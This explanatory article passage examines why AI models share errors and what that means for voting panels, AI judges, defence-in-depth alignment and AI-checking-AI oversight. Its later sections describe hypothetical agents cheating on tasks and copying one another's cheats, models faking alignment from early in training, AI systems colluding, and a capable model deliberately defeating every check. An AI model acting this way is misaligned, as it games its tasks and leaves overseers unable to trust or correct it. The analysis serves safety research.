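More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. The study compared only models of similar ability from different developers, and measured how much two models' answers agreed beyond what their accuracy alone would produce.

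Part of the trend may resemble the rise in the beta factor when engineers remove independent failures. As models improve, they make fewer careless slips, so shared misunderstandings could account for a larger share of the remaining errors. Question difficulty does not seem to be the main explanation, because Goel and colleagues found models only slightly more similar on harder questions.

Studies have also found strong correlations between models' errors on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

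*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, although a group of other models averaged 0.90. In the forecasting study, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. The studies may have used different versions of the models, but the difference suggests that a developer cannot assume that a value of q measured on one task applies to another.

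### Why separately built models share mistakes

AI companies train their models on much of the same text, so an error that is common on the internet can end up in all of them. The companies also use similar methods, usually training a model to predict text and then adjusting it with ratings of its answers. If raters at different companies prefer confident answers, several models may learn the same overconfidence. Some companies also train one model on another's output, which can pass on the first model's mistakes.

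It is hard to tell how much each cause contributes. In the Hugging Face data, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company gave matching wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Neither company had publicly described a connection, but such close agreement would be surprising if the models had no common origin.

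Gottschalk and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence that data matters more than architecture, at least for small image networks. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis is consistent with this: Mamba, a quite different architecture, did not seem to be enough to make language models' mistakes more diverse. They also found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

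Even without shared training, models can fail together on difficult inputs, as separately written programs do. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studied a two-stage system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Using the same model for both stages did not clearly increase the correlation between their errors compared with using two different models, so Li attributes the correlation to difficult samples. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case good models that give the same correct answer appear to share a mistake.

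### Nine judges worth two votes

If models' errors correlate, adding more models to a vote brings less and less benefit. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent votes. For n voters whose errors have an average correlation of r:

Effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

However many voters there are, they cannot be worth more than 1/r independent votes, where r is the average correlation between them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding similar models could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel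 was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 per cent of the time.

Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and included many items that people disagreed on. Some of the models' "errors" were therefore reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with numerical estimates, which have a definite answer. For 15 small models, the correlation between different models' errors was 0.59, so 30 estimates were worth about as much as 1.65 independent ones.

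The average correlation between pairs of models can understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. There were 17 problems that all the models failed, about two and a half times as many as the correlation between pairs predicted. The best model failed on 16.4 per cent of the problems, and the other 66 all failed too on about 31 per cent of those. With only 17 problems that every model failed, a few errors in the answer key or the grading could change the result noticeably.

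How often all the models fail together also depends on the question format. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered correctly, perhaps because one of dozens of models is likely to guess right. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions, there were ten that every model got wrong.

A majority vote can be wrong even when one of the models is right. In the Colombian study, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. The majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. Chen found that mixing models works better when they are about equally good. Combining three such models gave accuracy about 2.7 percentage points higher than combining three answers from the best one.

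### A million steps without an error

Voting worked very well in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move can ruin everything after it.

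The researchers split the task into single moves. For each one, they gave a language model the current position, the previous move and a strategy to follow, and asked it several times for the next move. An ordinary program accepted an answer once it led every other answer by a set number of votes. The program also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to contain errors. The system completed the whole puzzle without a mistake.

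Suppose the model gets one move in 500 wrong, its errors are independent, and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win. The wrong answer then wins with a probability of about (1/499)³, or eight in a billion. Over the whole puzzle, the chance of even one wrong move is less than 1 per cent. A vote between complete solutions would be useless, because without votes on individual moves each solution would contain about 2,000 errors. Lyons and Vanderkulk's computers benefited from frequent votes for the same reason.

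All the votes here came from the same model, which would be a poor choice for a difficult legal question. It worked because each move was easy and the prompt already contained the strategy, so the errors were mostly random and disappeared when the model was run again. If the model had consistently made the same mistake on one type of position, the majority would have been wrong every time. Few important tasks divide into a million small steps with a known method for each, but some routine work may.

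### When one model judges another

AI models can also fail when they judge answers instead of voting on them. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to decide whether other models' written answers were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67 per cent for a larger model from another family. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model scored 41 per cent and the larger one 51 per cent.

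Choosing a judge from another model family does not necessarily prevent shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how often two models both accept a false statement. They judged what a model accepted from its internal activity as well as from its answers. In one version of the internal measurements, using models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. In another version, that share rose slightly.

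The error rates were so high that accuracy mattered more than diversity. Suppose each of two models accepts a fifth of false statements. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8 per cent of false statements get past both models. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2 per cent, while halving each model's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2 per cent. If each model erred only once in 10,000 uses, the correlation would account for almost all of their joint errors, as it does for pumps and engines.

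Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A developer can ask each model about a pair of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one does not contradict itself, so this test cannot detect the error. Training models to be consistent may therefore make their mistakes harder to find.

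### How cheating could spread between agents

In all these cases, the models fail together because they have something in common. AI agents that work as a team can also influence one another. If one agent cheats by getting credit for a task without really doing it, a teammate that sees this might do the same.

This would resemble the engine fragments that cut all three hydraulic systems of a DC-10, because the first failure would cause the others. If cheating spreads this way, a team could be less reliable than a single agent. Suppose three agents work in turn, a majority decides the result, and each agent cheats on 2 per cent of tasks when it has seen no cheating. If they can't see one another's work, at least two cheat on about 0.12 per cent of tasks. If each can see the earlier work, and copies an accepted cheat nine times out of ten, at least two cheat on about 3.7 per cent of tasks,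 nearly twice the rate for a single agent.

A developer could keep agents from seeing one another's work until each has finished, as in an independent double check in a hospital. But the agents would then be unable to learn from one another's good work or correct mistakes early.

### Which alignment techniques could fail together

Alignment techniques are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. None is reliable enough alone, so many developers hope to combine several, an approach called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted some form of it. If ten techniques each failed 10 per cent of the time, and did so independently, all ten would fail at once one time in ten billion, but ten techniques that always failed together would be no better than one.

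Dung and Mai examined seven techniques:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback uses another AI's ratings, guided by written principles.
- Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- Iterated amplification has a person break hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do, then trains the AIs on the combined results.
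- Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

They then considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail.

| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |
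| A model pretends to be aligned from early in training | All except debate and Scientist AI |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | All except representation engineering and iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, debate, weak-to-strong training, iterated amplification, perhaps Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, debate, weak-to-strong training |
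| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, debate, weak-to-strong training |
| Developers are unwilling to accept the cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification, perhaps debate |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to adopt, but they share five of the seven conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only the first condition, so Dung and Mai suggest studying whether developers can combine the two.

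Dung and Mai sort the arguments carefully, but they call their analysis exploratory and do not estimate how likely each condition is or how often a technique would fail under it. Two techniques could both be vulnerable to collusion and still rarely fail together. Still, the analysis supports choosing research partly by whether a new technique would fail independently of existing ones. Suppose an existing technique fails 10 per cent of the time. If a second technique fails 5 per cent of the time, but only when the first also fails, both fail 5 per cent of the time. If a cruder technique fails 20 per cent of the time, but independently of the first, both fail 2 per cent of the time.

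### Can AI safely check AI?

Supporters of AI checking argue that a check does not have to be perfect or fully independent to be useful. If it catches half of the dangerous failures that other protections miss, and does no harm itself, it halves the remaining risk. In mammography, a program found half of the cancers that a radiologist had missed. An AI can also check far more work than people have time to read.

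Sceptics reply that multiplying the checks' failure probabilities is a poor guide when the system being checked is highly capable. A model that pretends to be aligned might deliberately produce whatever answer a check rewards, whereas a tired radiologist misses cancers by accident. The models that pass the first check are then the ones most able to pass the second, so q could be close to one even if each check works well on ordinary models. Two AIs from the same developer might also collude, or share the flaw that one is supposed to detect in the other.

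Both arguments can be right about different failures. Suppose 99 per cent of harmful outputs are ordinary mistakes, and each of three independent checks misses a tenth of them. The other 1 per cent come from a system that can defeat every check. Together, the checks would let through about 1.1 per cent of harmful outputs, and a fourth such check would lower this only to 1.01 per cent. If the outputs that defeat every check are also the ones that could cause a catastrophe, the checks would greatly reduce everyday harm but would not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

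The evidence on shared errors does not show how large that last group is. Kim, Goel and their colleagues tested models on exam questions, where the models had no apparent reason to mislead anyone. Their results give good reason to doubt that two similar models will catch each other's unintentional mistakes independently, but a low correlation between models' errors on such questions would not show that a checker could catch deliberate deception.

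The sceptics' argument is strongest against similar models that all judge the same written answer. It is weaker against checks that work in different ways, such as a computer-checked proof and an inspection of a model's internal workings, because defeating both would take different abilities. Even then, developers could cancel the benefit by becoming less careful. If a company adds a check that catches 90 per cent of dangerous failures and then releases a system that produces ten times as many, the public is no safer than before.
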